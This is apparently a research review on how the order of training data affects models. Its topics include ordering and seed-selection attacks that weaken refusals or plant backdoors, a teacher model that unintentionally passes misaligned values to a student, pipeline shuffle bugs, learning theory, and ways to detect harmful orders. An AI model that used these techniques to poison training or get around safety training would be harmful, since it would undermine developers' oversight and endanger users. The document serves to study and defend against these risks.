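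They would also need a trustworthy measure of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned models to be misaligned and then aligned again. The models seemed to recover very quickly, as if they had kept a tendency to behave well. Most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the replies in the training data. A study of environment order could easily be misled in the same way if its environments encouraged replies of different lengths.

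### A teacher model that exploits order by accident

LeDoux is less worried about a human attacker than about a training process that finds useful orders without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer uses one model, the teacher, to select or write training data for another, the student, and then trains the teacher to improve the student's results. If the teacher also controls the order of the data, some orders will help the student learn faster, and training will reward the teacher for producing them even if it doesn't understand why they work.

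The same sequences could influence how the student solves its tasks, as LeDoux's stride order influenced which frequencies a network used. An audit of the examples or the overall data mix wouldn't reveal this, and the developer would notice only that the teacher was unusually good. If each student then taught the next model, the effects might build up over generations.

The argument is plausible for faster learning, since GraB already finds better orders automatically. LeDoux goes further and argues that if even an arbitrary fixed order let a network generalize, a teacher optimized to improve its student should find an order at least as effective. But that network was learning modular arithmetic, which suits fixed orders unusually well.

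The weakest step in the argument is the one from faster learning to different values. A teacher rewarded for its student's test scores has no incentive to change the student's values, so any change would be a side effect of the sequences that raise scores. Such side effects could be harmless or vary randomly between students. A teacher that can select or write examples also has easier ways to improve its student than reordering them, since changes in exposure or content have usually had larger effects than changes in order.

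Changes to the content of training data can also pass on bad behaviour without looking suspicious. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) studied student models that became misaligned after training on seemingly harmless data from a misaligned teacher. The choice of data affected how misaligned a student became, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks showed the most misalignment. This makes it more credible that a teacher could influence a student's values unnoticed, although Askin didn't test whether the order of the data mattered.

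LeDoux ran no experiment with a teacher model. The paper compares four preset training orders on arithmetic, and the rest of the argument is extrapolation. A direct test would give a teacher a fixed dataset, let it choose only the order of the examples, and reward it for the student's accuracy. Researchers could then compare the student's refusals and its choices in dilemmas with those of students trained on the same data in random order.

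## How much do ordinary shuffles and pipeline mistakes matter?

An attacker or teacher model that orders data deliberately has to have a larger effect than random shuffling, which usually makes only a small difference. Reshuffling the post-training data changes how often jailbreaks succeed on a one-billion-parameter model by about two percentage points. Pipeline mistakes can do more damage, mainly when they leave the data sorted. An attacker who can only pick the random seed might make a model refuse somewhat less often, but would almost certainly fail to plant a backdoor.

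### How much do results vary between shuffles?

Fine-tuning on small datasets used to give erratic results. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four classification tasks. In each run, one random seed set the starting weights of a new final layer and another set the order of the data. On three of the tasks, the runs covered all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model.

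Across all the RTE runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. It was still 6.6 or 6.7 points when only the seed for the starting weights or only the seed for the training order varied. Most of the variation therefore came from the combination of the two seeds, or from other randomness in training, so an order that worked well with one set of starting weights didn't reliably work well with another. Some runs failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common label, which inflated the standard deviation.

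Dodge and colleagues report that the best and worst orders had significantly different average results on every task. But 25 orders form 300 pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look significant by chance. The largest task, with 67,000 training examples, is the only one where the difference between orders is too big to explain this way.

More recent measurements show a much smaller spread. In the study of optimizer memory, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixes of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each, using AdamW, an optimizer whose memory enlarges order effects. The last column below uses Sweeney's formula to calculate how many shuffles of each mix a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

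| Learning rate | Standard deviation of loss across shuffles | Average gap between mixes | Single comparisons with the opposite ranking | Shuffles needed per mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.0008 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 | 43.7% | 174 |

Users would hardly notice differences this small. The differences matter more to developers who choose between data mixes after training once on each, because at the highest learning rate that choice is close to random.

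*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy was generally consistent, with two outliers among the 50 runs. However, pairs of models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't isolate the effect of data order, because each run's random seed also changed the starting weights and how the software packed documents into training sequences.

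### Do safety measures vary more?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on safety, because its post-training seed changes only the order of the examples. The study started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. Each base model went through SFT and DPO twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The resulting 150 models answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals.

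The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its dataset by 3.44 points. Together, these figures imply that post-training order has a standard deviation of about

$$3.44 \times \sqrt{\frac{19}{32+19}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

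This is a rough upper estimate. It includes any hardware noise, and the two inputs handle errors by the refusal classifier differently.

Post-training order had even less effect on which prompts worked. The rates at which two models failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984 when only the post-training order differed, and 0.811 when the models came from different pretraining runs on the same data. Still, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates differed between the two models in a third of the pairs where only post-training order varied, although random variation in the replies caused some of those differences.

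Other studies found larger differences, but they didn't separate order from other effects of the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, though random sampling of the replies also contributed to that range. The seed affected how much safety declined, but fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe with every seed.

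Over-refusal may vary more between random seeds than harmful compliance does. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several versions of Qwen3-8B across 12 epochs. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe replies and 8.0 points in the rate of refusing harmless requests.

### Is it the order, the starting weights or the hardware?

In the small networks that Ganesh and colleagues trained on census data, order was clearly the main cause of variation in fairness. They trained 50 networks with the same sequence of shuffles but different starting weights, and another 50 with the same starting weights but different shuffles. Fairness scores in the first group rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 in the second group.

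Starting weights mattered about as much as example order in Dodge and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because those runs lasted only three epochs. The census networks trained for 300 epochs, and their fairness depended heavily on the most recent batches.

Chang and colleagues got a very different result for pretraining. They repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. After post-training, the models' jailbreak results correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. This is probably because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting rounding differences can grow over a long run.

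Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order with another run did not make a model's jailbreak results detectably more similar to that run's. So a new pretraining order seems to be one of several small disturbances that can each lead to a different model, and keeping the order fixed doesn't remove the others. These reruns covered one dataset, and hardware noise may matter less in shorter post-training runs.

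### Which pipeline mistakes do harm?

The harm from sorted data is well documented. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained linear models and image classifiers on shuffled data and on the same data sorted by label. Reading the sorted files in order gave significantly lower accuracy. Shuffling once before training worked about as well as shuffling before every epoch. Sorted files are common because databases often group records by date or category.

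Sorting by source probably causes similar problems in language models. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides, advises developers to draw every batch from a fixed mixture of sources instead of joining the sources end to end, because a model can forget the earlier ones. The slides don't measure how much a model forgets.

A shuffle buffer can hide the problem without solving it. Suppose a file contains 500,000 negative examples followed by 500,000 positive ones, and the loader has a buffer of 100,000. It fills the buffer from the start of the file, draws one example at random for training, replaces it with the next example in the file, and repeats. The first positive example can't enter the buffer until 400,000 negative ones have left, so the model trains only on negatives for the first 40% of the epoch. In the last 30% of the epoch, over 95% of the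 examples in the buffer are positive.

Xu and colleagues tested buffers that held 10% of the data. Accuracy was better than with no shuffling but worse than with a full shuffle. Their method, CorgiPile, reads random blocks from all over the file and shuffles the examples from several blocks together. It came close to a full shuffle. A later version, *Corgi^2* (2023), still did worse than full shuffling on CIFAR-100 with a 1% buffer.

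Even a shuffle that covers the whole dataset can be too regular. Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter language model, chose the item at position $x$ with the formula

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of items. This uses every item once if $a$ and $N$ have no common factor. But if $a$ is 3, the loader reads every third item and sweeps through the file from start to finish three times, so any sorted sections reappear in each sweep.

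Near step 190,000 of 192,000, Marin 32B's training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while its loss on evaluation data didn't change. The team suspected that the shuffle was producing batches of related text. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), a stronger shuffle eliminated the shift. The rerun's average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but the team had also replaced mathematical data that contained leaked test questions, so the gain doesn't measure the harm from the bad shuffle. The learning rate had nearly finished falling by then, which may have limited the damage.

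Another common mistake is to repeat the same random order in every epoch. When training runs on several processors, PyTorch's distributed sampler seeds each shuffle with the sum of a fixed seed and the epoch number. *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* warns that the order never changes unless the user's code passes each new epoch number to the sampler. Alexander, in *How to get DistributedRandomSampler to use a new random order*, reported the same fault in PyTorch's C++ library.

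Repeating a random order is probably harmless in most cases, judging by Xu and colleagues' results for shuffling once, and it helped LeDoux's network learn modular arithmetic. The sampler's formula also affects comparisons between seeds, because seed 0 in its second epoch produces the same shuffle as seed 1 in its first. Two runs with neighbouring seeds therefore use mostly the same orders, one epoch apart.

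Restarting after a crash can change how often a model sees each example, as well as the order. Determined AI's *Python API determined.pytorch.samplers* explains that resuming code must skip the finished data only once, or the loader will omit it from every later epoch. The code must also shuffle before it skips. Suppose a job crashes halfway through an epoch, restarts with a different shuffle and skips the first half of the new order. On average, a quarter of the examples then appear twice in that epoch and a quarter never appear. There don't seem to be published measurements of how much this harms a model, and the effect may be slight in a long run with many epochs.

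The last fault concerns worker processes, which prepare data in parallel and can make identical random choices if they all start with the same random state. *Effect of np.random.seed(epoch) inside DistributedSampler.set_epoch()?*, a PyTorch forum discussion, follows up on a report that a loader's random numbers from the numerical library NumPy repeated every epoch. If workers use these numbers only to crop images, the fault makes the crops less varied but doesn't affect the order. If workers use them to select examples, several may select the same ones. The discussion doesn't measure any harm, but frozen crops may have contributed to the accuracy loss in the ordering attacks by Shumailov and colleagues.

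### What can an attacker gain by choosing the seed?

Ordinary variation between seeds limits what an attacker can achieve by choosing the seed. A reader suggested this attack in reply to *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the most extreme of 1,000 is expected to lie about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. The table applies this figure to the estimated spread in jailbreak results and to Sweeney's measured spread at the middle learning rate.

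| Seeds tried | Expected extreme, in standard deviations | Increase in failures to refuse | Increase in held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 points | 0.003 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.3 points | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.8 points | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10.2 points | 0.008 |

The average failure rate in Chang and colleagues' experiment was about 53% by their classifier's count, so trying 1,000 shuffles might raise it to 60%. That would be a real loss of safety, but each try requires a full post-training run. The first ten tries would give almost half of that increase.

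The attacker's gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the developer's run has its own hardware noise. If half the variance came from the seed and half from the hardware, the developer's model would show only about 3.4 of the 6.8 points on average. The attacker also needs the developer's exact data and settings, since the same seed gives a different order if the dataset changes.

Small networks with volatile fairness scores are a better target. Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied about as much between epochs of one run as between separate runs, so an attacker can test 200 shuffles in a single run of 200 epochs. The attacker can do even better by designing an unfair order, as these researchers did.

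Seed selection is much less promising for backdoors. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, clean models trained with batches of 32 gave triggered images the target label 11% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2 points across target classes. If shuffles had a similar spread, the best of 1,000 would reach about 17%, and the best of all 18 quintillion or so 64-bit seeds would be expected to reach only about 29%. These estimates assume a normal distribution, and nobody knows whether that holds so far from the mean, but a seed that produced a reliable trigger would have to be an extreme outlier.

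Gradient matching avoids this limit because the attacker chooses again at every step. Suppose each random batch pushes the model towards the backdoor by a random, independent amount. If the attacker picks the best of 300 batches ten times in a row, the expected total push is about 29 times the standard deviation for one batch. If the attacker instead tests 3,000 complete sequences of ten random batches, the expected push from the best sequence is only about 11 times that standard deviation. Someone who picks a seed has to accept the whole sequence, including any batches that push the other way.

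Planted data has a much larger effect than ordinary shuffles or pipeline mistakes. In an initial test with a single seed, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports 1.7% attack success with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Adding those 15 examples changed the success rate more than any realistic search over seeds could.

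## What does learning theory guarantee when an adversary picks the order?

The experiments so far tested particular orders on particular networks. Learning theorists study what a learner can achieve when examples may arrive in any order, including the worst one, an assumption called adversarial presentation. Some learners succeed in every order, and a few produce the same result in any order. The result of ordinary SGD depends on order, and the theorems that cover it concern how low its loss gets. They don't determine which of several equally good networks it finds.

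In most of this theory, the adversary chooses both the examples and their order, so a proof that a learner fails does not always show that order alone caused the failure.

### Learning a language from examples in any order

In 1967, Mark Gold asked when a learner can work out an unknown language from a stream of its sentences. A language here is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one and presents its strings in any order, with repeats allowed, as long as every string appears at least once. Gold called such a stream a text. After each string, the learner guesses a language and gets no feedback. It succeeds if, for every candidate and every text, it keeps the same correct guess from some point on.

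According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, no learner can do this even for the regular languages, which are among the simplest infinite families. A learner can do it for all context-sensitive languages, a far larger family, if it has an "informant", a source that labels each string as belonging to the language or not.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof of the negative result. In a version where the strings are numbers, the candidate languages are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive integers. The adversary presents 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then presents 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and continues this way. If at some stage the learner never guesses the current set, the adversary keeps presenting that set's members forever, and the learner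 fails on a finite language. Otherwise, every positive integer eventually appears, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on the set of all positive integers.

Johnson also corrects some common misreadings of the theorem. It is about collections of languages, since a learner can learn any single language by always guessing it. The complexity of the individual languages doesn't matter, and a learner with better built-in biases would still fail on the same collection.

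This result depends on the adversary's control over the order. Lange and Zeugmann, in *Set-Driven and Rearrangement-Independent Learning of Recursive Languages*, define a "canonical text", which goes through all possible strings in a standard order, presenting each string that belongs to the language and repeating the last string presented whenever one doesn't. For example, the canonical text for the language {1, 2, 3} is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on. A learner that knows this convention can guess "all positive integers" until the first repeat and then switch to the finite set it has seen, which works for every candidate. Each repeat shows that some string is missing from the language, so a canonical text contains the same information as an informant. An adversary can destroy that information by rearranging the strings, without altering any of them.

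Gold's adversary can also repeat strings, so it can change more than the order. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version that needs no repeats. The candidate sets include the set of all integers and, for each integer n, the set of integers from n upwards. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". It then lists −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped until the learner guesses "−1 and above", then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. Each integer appears exactly once, and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

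### Can a learner reach a point where order stops mattering?

If a learner succeeds on a language for every order of its strings, then some finite sequence of those strings is a "locking sequence". After the learner sees it, its guess is correct, and no further strings from the language can change that guess, whatever their order. *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information* (2020) credits this observation to a 1975 paper by Blum and Blum.

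The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a learner succeeds in every order but has no locking sequence. Then whenever its guess was correct, some continuation from the same language would change it. The adversary could present that continuation, add the next string that hasn't yet appeared, and repeat. The resulting stream would include every string in the language, so it would be a legitimate text, but the learner would never settle on the right answer, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeds in every order.

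If a training process had this property, an attacker who could only reorder the remaining genuine data could no longer change the learner's guess. But the theorem guarantees only that a locking sequence exists, and a learner can succeed on a text that does not begin with one. The protection also covers only further strings from the true language, so poisoned data could still change the guess.

SGD with a fixed learning rate generally doesn't lock the parameters in place, because any batch with a nonzero gradient at the current parameters will move them. Lowering the learning rate to zero does lock them, but it does so whether the network is good or bad.

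### Learners that depend only on the set of examples

A learner could avoid the problem by ignoring order. Lange and Zeugmann compare learners by how much information about the stream they can use.

| Learner | What its guess can depend on | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | The strings, their order and any repeats | Nothing |
| Rearrangement-independent | The set of strings so far and the length of the stream | Nothing, for learning in the limit |
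| Set-driven | Only the set of strings so far | Some collections that other computable learners can handle |

The small difference between the last two rows is surprising, since the length of the stream contains no information about the language. One explanation, due to Fulk, is that a program may need many steps to check whether a guess fits, and it can use the length of the stream to set how many steps it runs. A set-driven program can't do this when the adversary repeats old strings, because its input stays the same. Lange and Zeugmann note that the disadvantage disappears if the learner can be any mathematical function, including one that no program can compute.

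The disadvantage of ignoring order also disappears for some computable learners. A conservative learner changes its guess only when a string contradicts it. Lange and Zeugmann prove that set-driven conservative learners can learn every collection that other conservative learners can, provided they may use extra hypotheses outside the collection. So, at least in this theory, a learner can ignore order with little or no loss in what it can learn.

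Ignoring order fully protects learners only once they have received the same examples. Before then, the adversary still controls which examples each learner has seen, so two set-driven learners that stop after 100 of 1,000 strings could make very different guesses.

### Producing valid sentences without identifying the language

Gold required the learner to identify the exact language, but a language model only has to produce acceptable text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but asked the algorithm to output a string after each one it sees. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, every output belongs to the true language and hasn't yet appeared in the stream. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable list of infinite languages, whatever order the adversary picks.

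Their method first numbers the candidates. After $t$ strings, it takes the first $t$ candidates and discards any that lack one of those strings. A remaining candidate is "critical" if it is contained in every remaining candidate before it on the list. The method picks the last critical candidate and outputs a new string from it.

This works because the examples eventually rule out every candidate listed before the true language that doesn't contain all of it. Such a candidate lacks at least one string of the true language, and that string must eventually appear, whatever the order. Only finitely many candidates come earlier, so the true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the true language, so its strings are valid too, although the algorithm never identifies which candidate is the true one.

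The adversary can still decide how long the algorithm takes to start producing only valid outputs. For candidate languages that are evenly spaced sequences of integers plus a finite number of exceptions, Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a simple strategy: take the two largest numbers so far, $i$ and $j$, with $j$ the larger, and output $j + (j - i)$. Suppose the true language is 0, 10, 20 and so on, with 1,001 and 1,004 as exceptions. If the stream starts with 1,010 and 1,020, every output from the second step on is valid. If it starts with the two exceptions and then lists the multiples of 10 in order from 0, the algorithm outputs 1,007 repeatedly and produces nothing valid until step 105. By repeating examples, the adversary can make the delay as long as it likes.

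*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes two stricter goals that limit this power. The time to success can depend on the language but not the order in non-uniform generation, and on neither in uniform generation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that uniform generation is possible for any finite list of languages, if time is measured by the number of distinct strings seen. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidate languages. If one contains all strings and the other only those of even length, the adversary can hold back the odd-length strings for as long as it likes.

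Later papers give the adversary more power or the algorithm less:

- A 2025 paper with the same main title, *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), constructs two collections whose union defeats every generator. The adversary builds its order in stages, much as in Gold's proof. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the union is too large to list.
- In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), the adversary presents only part of the language, and generation is still possible.
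- *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) considers a generator that can use only the current string. If some string makes it produce an invalid output, the adversary can insert that string after every other one and force the same mistake forever. The paper therefore also studies streams in which each string appears only finitely often. For generators with full memory, repeats make no difference to which collections they can handle.

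The memoryless case is closer to replacement than to reordering, because the adversary succeeds by repeating one genuine example.

All these results guarantee validity, but the valid output can be very narrow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the true language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) studies how much of the language a generator can cover while remaining valid. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) gets stronger coverage results by restricting which streams the adversary can choose, so the order seems to matter more for coverage than for validity.

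### A thousand mistakes or fifteen

Online learning theory counts the mistakes a learner makes while it is learning. In each round, the learner receives an example, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines a mistake bound as a limit on the total number of wrong predictions that holds for every sequence of examples in which some rule from a known class labels every example correctly.

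In the 1980s, Nick Littlestone found the best possible mistake bound for deterministic learners. It uses trees with an example at each branching point and one branch for each of the example's two possible labels. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. An adversary can force one mistake per level by walking down this tree and always choosing the label that the learner didn't predict. Littlestone proved that a well-designed learner never makes more mistakes than that, as *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) recounts.

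An adversary can make a deterministic learner wrong in every round, even when the learner only has to learn a threshold on the unit interval. Each threshold rule labels a number between 0 and 1 "high" if it is at or above the threshold and "low" otherwise. A sensible learner puts its threshold halfway between the largest number labelled low so far and the smallest labelled high, starting from 0 and 1. The adversary presents that halfway point, the learner predicts "high", and the adversary labels it "low". The first point is 0.5, the next are 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and after 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, although some threshold fits all the labels. The adversary can do the same to any deterministic learner by halving the remaining interval each time, so threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

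Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out all 1,000 labelled points in advance. Rearranging them is then a strict order-only change.

| Order of the same 1,000 labelled points | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Smallest first (the adversary's order) | 1,000 |
| Random | 7.5 on average |
| Largest first | 1 |

The final threshold is the same in all three cases because it depends only on $a$ and $b$, which depend only on the set of points. The order still greatly changes the number of mistakes, so mistake bounds are a poor guide to whether order affects the finished model.

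A learner that predicts at random does only a little better against the adversary. If the adversary keeps halving the interval and chooses each label with a fair coin, any learner averages 500 mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

Finite precision and advance knowledge of the examples weaken the adversary much more. A computer that stores thresholds as 64-bit numbers has at most $2^{64}$ of them. If a learner always predicts the label given by most of the thresholds that fit the earlier labels, each mistake eliminates at least half of those thresholds, so the learner makes at most 64 mistakes. Knowing the examples in advance helps the learner even more. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) studies learners that receive the unlabelled examples before the first round. With 1,000 known points, thresholds can produce only 1,001 different sets of labels, so the same strategy makes at most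 nine mistakes in any order.

### Why a random order is so much safer

The figure of 7.5 is for one set of points, but for any 1,000 points with labels that fit some threshold, the expected number of mistakes in random order is at most about 15. The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning all orders of the examples are equally likely.

The learner can make a mistake in round $t$ only if the new point falls between $a$ and $b$. The point then becomes either the new largest "low" or the new smallest "high". At most two of the first $t$ points have one of these roles. After a uniform shuffle, each of those $t$ points is equally likely to have arrived last, so the probability of a mistake in round $t$ is at most $2/t$. Adding up the rounds gives

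$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \le 2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1{1000}\right) \approx 15$$

The adversary can choose the points and labels however it likes, as long as it doesn't control the shuffle.

*Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) extends this contrast to other classes of rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension determines whether a class is learnable when examples arrive in random order, as it does when they are independent random samples. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger one "low".

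Their bound also covers data that no rule fits perfectly. If $d$ is the VC dimension and $T$ the number of rounds, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best single rule by at most

$$8\sqrt{d\,T\log(T/d)}$$

For thresholds, this bound is about 30,000 extra mistakes in a million rounds, or 3%. In 1,000 rounds it is about 665, which is hardly a useful guarantee. The bound of 15 is much tighter because it assumes that some threshold is always right.

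Random order differs slightly from independent sampling because each item in a shuffled dataset appears only once. Bernasconi and colleagues built an algorithm that works with independent samples but fails in random order. It repeatedly chooses between actions, and it sticks with the first action until it sees the same loss twice. If the losses are drawn independently from 10,000 values, the first repeat takes at most about 200 rounds on average, and the algorithm then switches to a sound strategy. If the losses are a shuffled list of 10,000 different values, the algorithm never sees a repeat, so it keeps choosing the first action and its total loss is about 5,000 higher than it would have been with the alternative.

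That algorithm is contrived. Bernasconi and colleagues also give a general method for adapting algorithms designed for independent samples, in which the algorithm trains on random draws from past data before processing the next block. With this change, the guarantees for random order are usually about as good as those for independent samples.

### Does SGD converge in every order?

Optimization theory covers SGD directly, and its results for simple losses are reassuring. If the average loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, it has a single minimum. With a suitably small learning rate and enough epochs, SGD approaches that minimum whatever the order of the examples, though the order affects how fast it gets there.

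*How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?* (2019) and *Permutation-Based SGD* (2021) compare convergence rates for $n$ examples and $k$ epochs. The table uses those for quadratic losses and ignores constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Order | Excess loss shrinks like | 1,000 examples, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| New shuffle every epoch | $1/(nk)^2 + 1/(nk^3)$ | 0.0000000011 |
| One shuffle, reused | $1/(nk^2)$ | 0.0000001 |
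| Independent draws with replacement | $1/(nk)$ | 0.00001 |
| Worst fixed order | $1/k^2$ | 0.0001 |

A single shuffle does 1,000 times better than the worst fixed order here, and reshuffling every epoch does about 90 times better than that. A carefully chosen order can do even better. *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (2023) proves that GraB, which reorders the examples using their gradients, converges at the best rate any choice of permutations can achieve.

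In the earlier one-parameter example, the average loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.5$, and each epoch of the adversary's order has twenty steps on source A followed by twenty on source B. After many epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ ends each epoch at 0.89, far from the minimum. With a rate of 0.01 it ends at 0.55, and with 0.001 at 0.505. The adversary's order slows training, since a lower rate needs more epochs, but it can't keep $\theta$ away from the minimum if the developer lowers the rate enough. A developer who makes only one pass through the data can't use this remedy.

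Neural networks don't have convex losses, but some convergence results don't require convexity. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* (2022) derives bounds that cover both random reshuffling and a fixed order. But these theorems typically guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at many points, and they don't determine which one SGD reaches.

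A second one-parameter example shows why this matters. Suppose the losses on A and B are

$$L_A = \tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2 + 0.3\,\theta, \qquad L_B = \tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2 - 0.3\,\theta$$

The average of the two has equally good minima at −1 and 1. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, alternating steps take $\theta$ to about −0.98 if they begin with A and about 0.98 if they begin with B. Both runs use the same examples equally often and reach exactly the same average loss.

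The starting point is highly sensitive to order and was chosen to make the effect as large as possible. From $\theta = 0.1$, both alternating orders end near 1. The convergence theorems don't establish how often the training of a large network passes through points this sensitive, which is an empirical question.

### What carries over to neural networks?

The exchangeability argument also applies to neural networks, because it requires no assumptions about the learner. After a uniform shuffle, every example is equally likely to land in the final batch, so no data source can consistently benefit from appearing late in training. This holds only if nobody chose the random seed for its effects, and different shuffles can still produce different networks.

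The mistake bounds carry over much less well. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the majority strategy would make at most 16 billion mistakes on labels that some setting fits. That bound is too large to be useful, and no computer could check every setting's prediction. SGD doesn't follow this strategy, so the theorem doesn't bound its mistakes.

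The results on set-driven learners don't apply to SGD either, because two updates can lead to different parameters depending on their order, as the bracket shows. Gradient descent on the full dataset comes much closer to being set-driven. Each update averages over all the examples, so with the same starting parameters, reordering the examples has no effect beyond rounding errors. The result still depends on how often each example appears, so this method offers no protection against replacement. Full-dataset gradient descent also takes too much computation for most training.

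These theorems are even further from covering values. A mistake bound limits errors during training, and a convergence theorem concerns the training loss. Two networks could satisfy both and still treat an unfamiliar request differently, as the runs that ended at −0.98 and 0.98 suggest. If the "language" is defined as the set of acceptable replies, the theorem on language generation guarantees only that the replies will eventually be acceptable. Two training orders could still produce generators that draw on different parts of that set, such as one that habitually refuses and one that habitually gives careful answers.

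## How can a harmful order be detected or prevented?

A uniform shuffle protects a network from a harmful order only if nobody chose the shuffle for its effects. This is hard to check after training, because the examples look normal and the final weights keep only a faint trace of their order. A developer can instead use a public random number to set the order, record every batch, and have an auditor repeat parts of the training. These steps make widespread tampering risky, but the auditor can still miss tampering confined to a few updates.

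### Why inspecting the examples isn't enough

In a strict order-only attack, every example is genuine and appears as often as it should. A filter that reads one example at a time gives the same results in any order, and so does any statistic of the whole dataset.

Judging examples by their effect on a model, instead of their content, doesn't reveal a harmful order either. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for examples that weaken a model's safety but look harmless, so content filters often miss them. They computed the gradient that each of 939,343 post-training examples produces in a reference model, then removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe replies. Training on the rest reduced the success of one jailbreak attack by up to 22%. But the reference model doesn't change during scoring, so reordering the dataset wouldn't change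 the scores.

An auditor with a record of the batches can test whether their order was random. Suppose half the data is code. A random batch of 256 then contains 128 code examples on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a batch with 200 would be strong evidence against a random shuffle. This test would catch a file sorted by source. If the record includes each example's loss, the test would also catch the batches of similar-loss examples that caused most of the damage in the 2021 attacks.

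It would probably miss the backdoors from the same study. Each attack batch was the closest match among 300 random draws, so its mix of classes would look ordinary.

### Can gradients give away a harmful order?

LeDoux proposes watching for signs of a consistent order during training. The share of the gradient that LeDoux attributes to order can't be used to detect one, because it was nearly the same in all four runs of the modular-arithmetic experiment. The runs did differ in the similarity between the gradients of batches up to 50 steps apart, and in the curvature of the loss along the previous batch's gradient. The table gives values for two more measurements that differed, both describing how the Adam optimizer adjusts its steps.

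| Order | Adam's step relative to a plain gradient step, late in training | Variation in step size between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh shuffling | About 100 times | 10.6 |
| Fixed random | 345 times | 6.6 |
| Stride | 212 times | 5.7 |
| Sorted by answer | 6 times | Not reported |

The sorted order was easy to detect because its average gradients in consecutive epochs pointed in opposing directions about 70% of the time. But the network trained on it never learned anything, so its developer would hardly need a special monitor to notice the problem.

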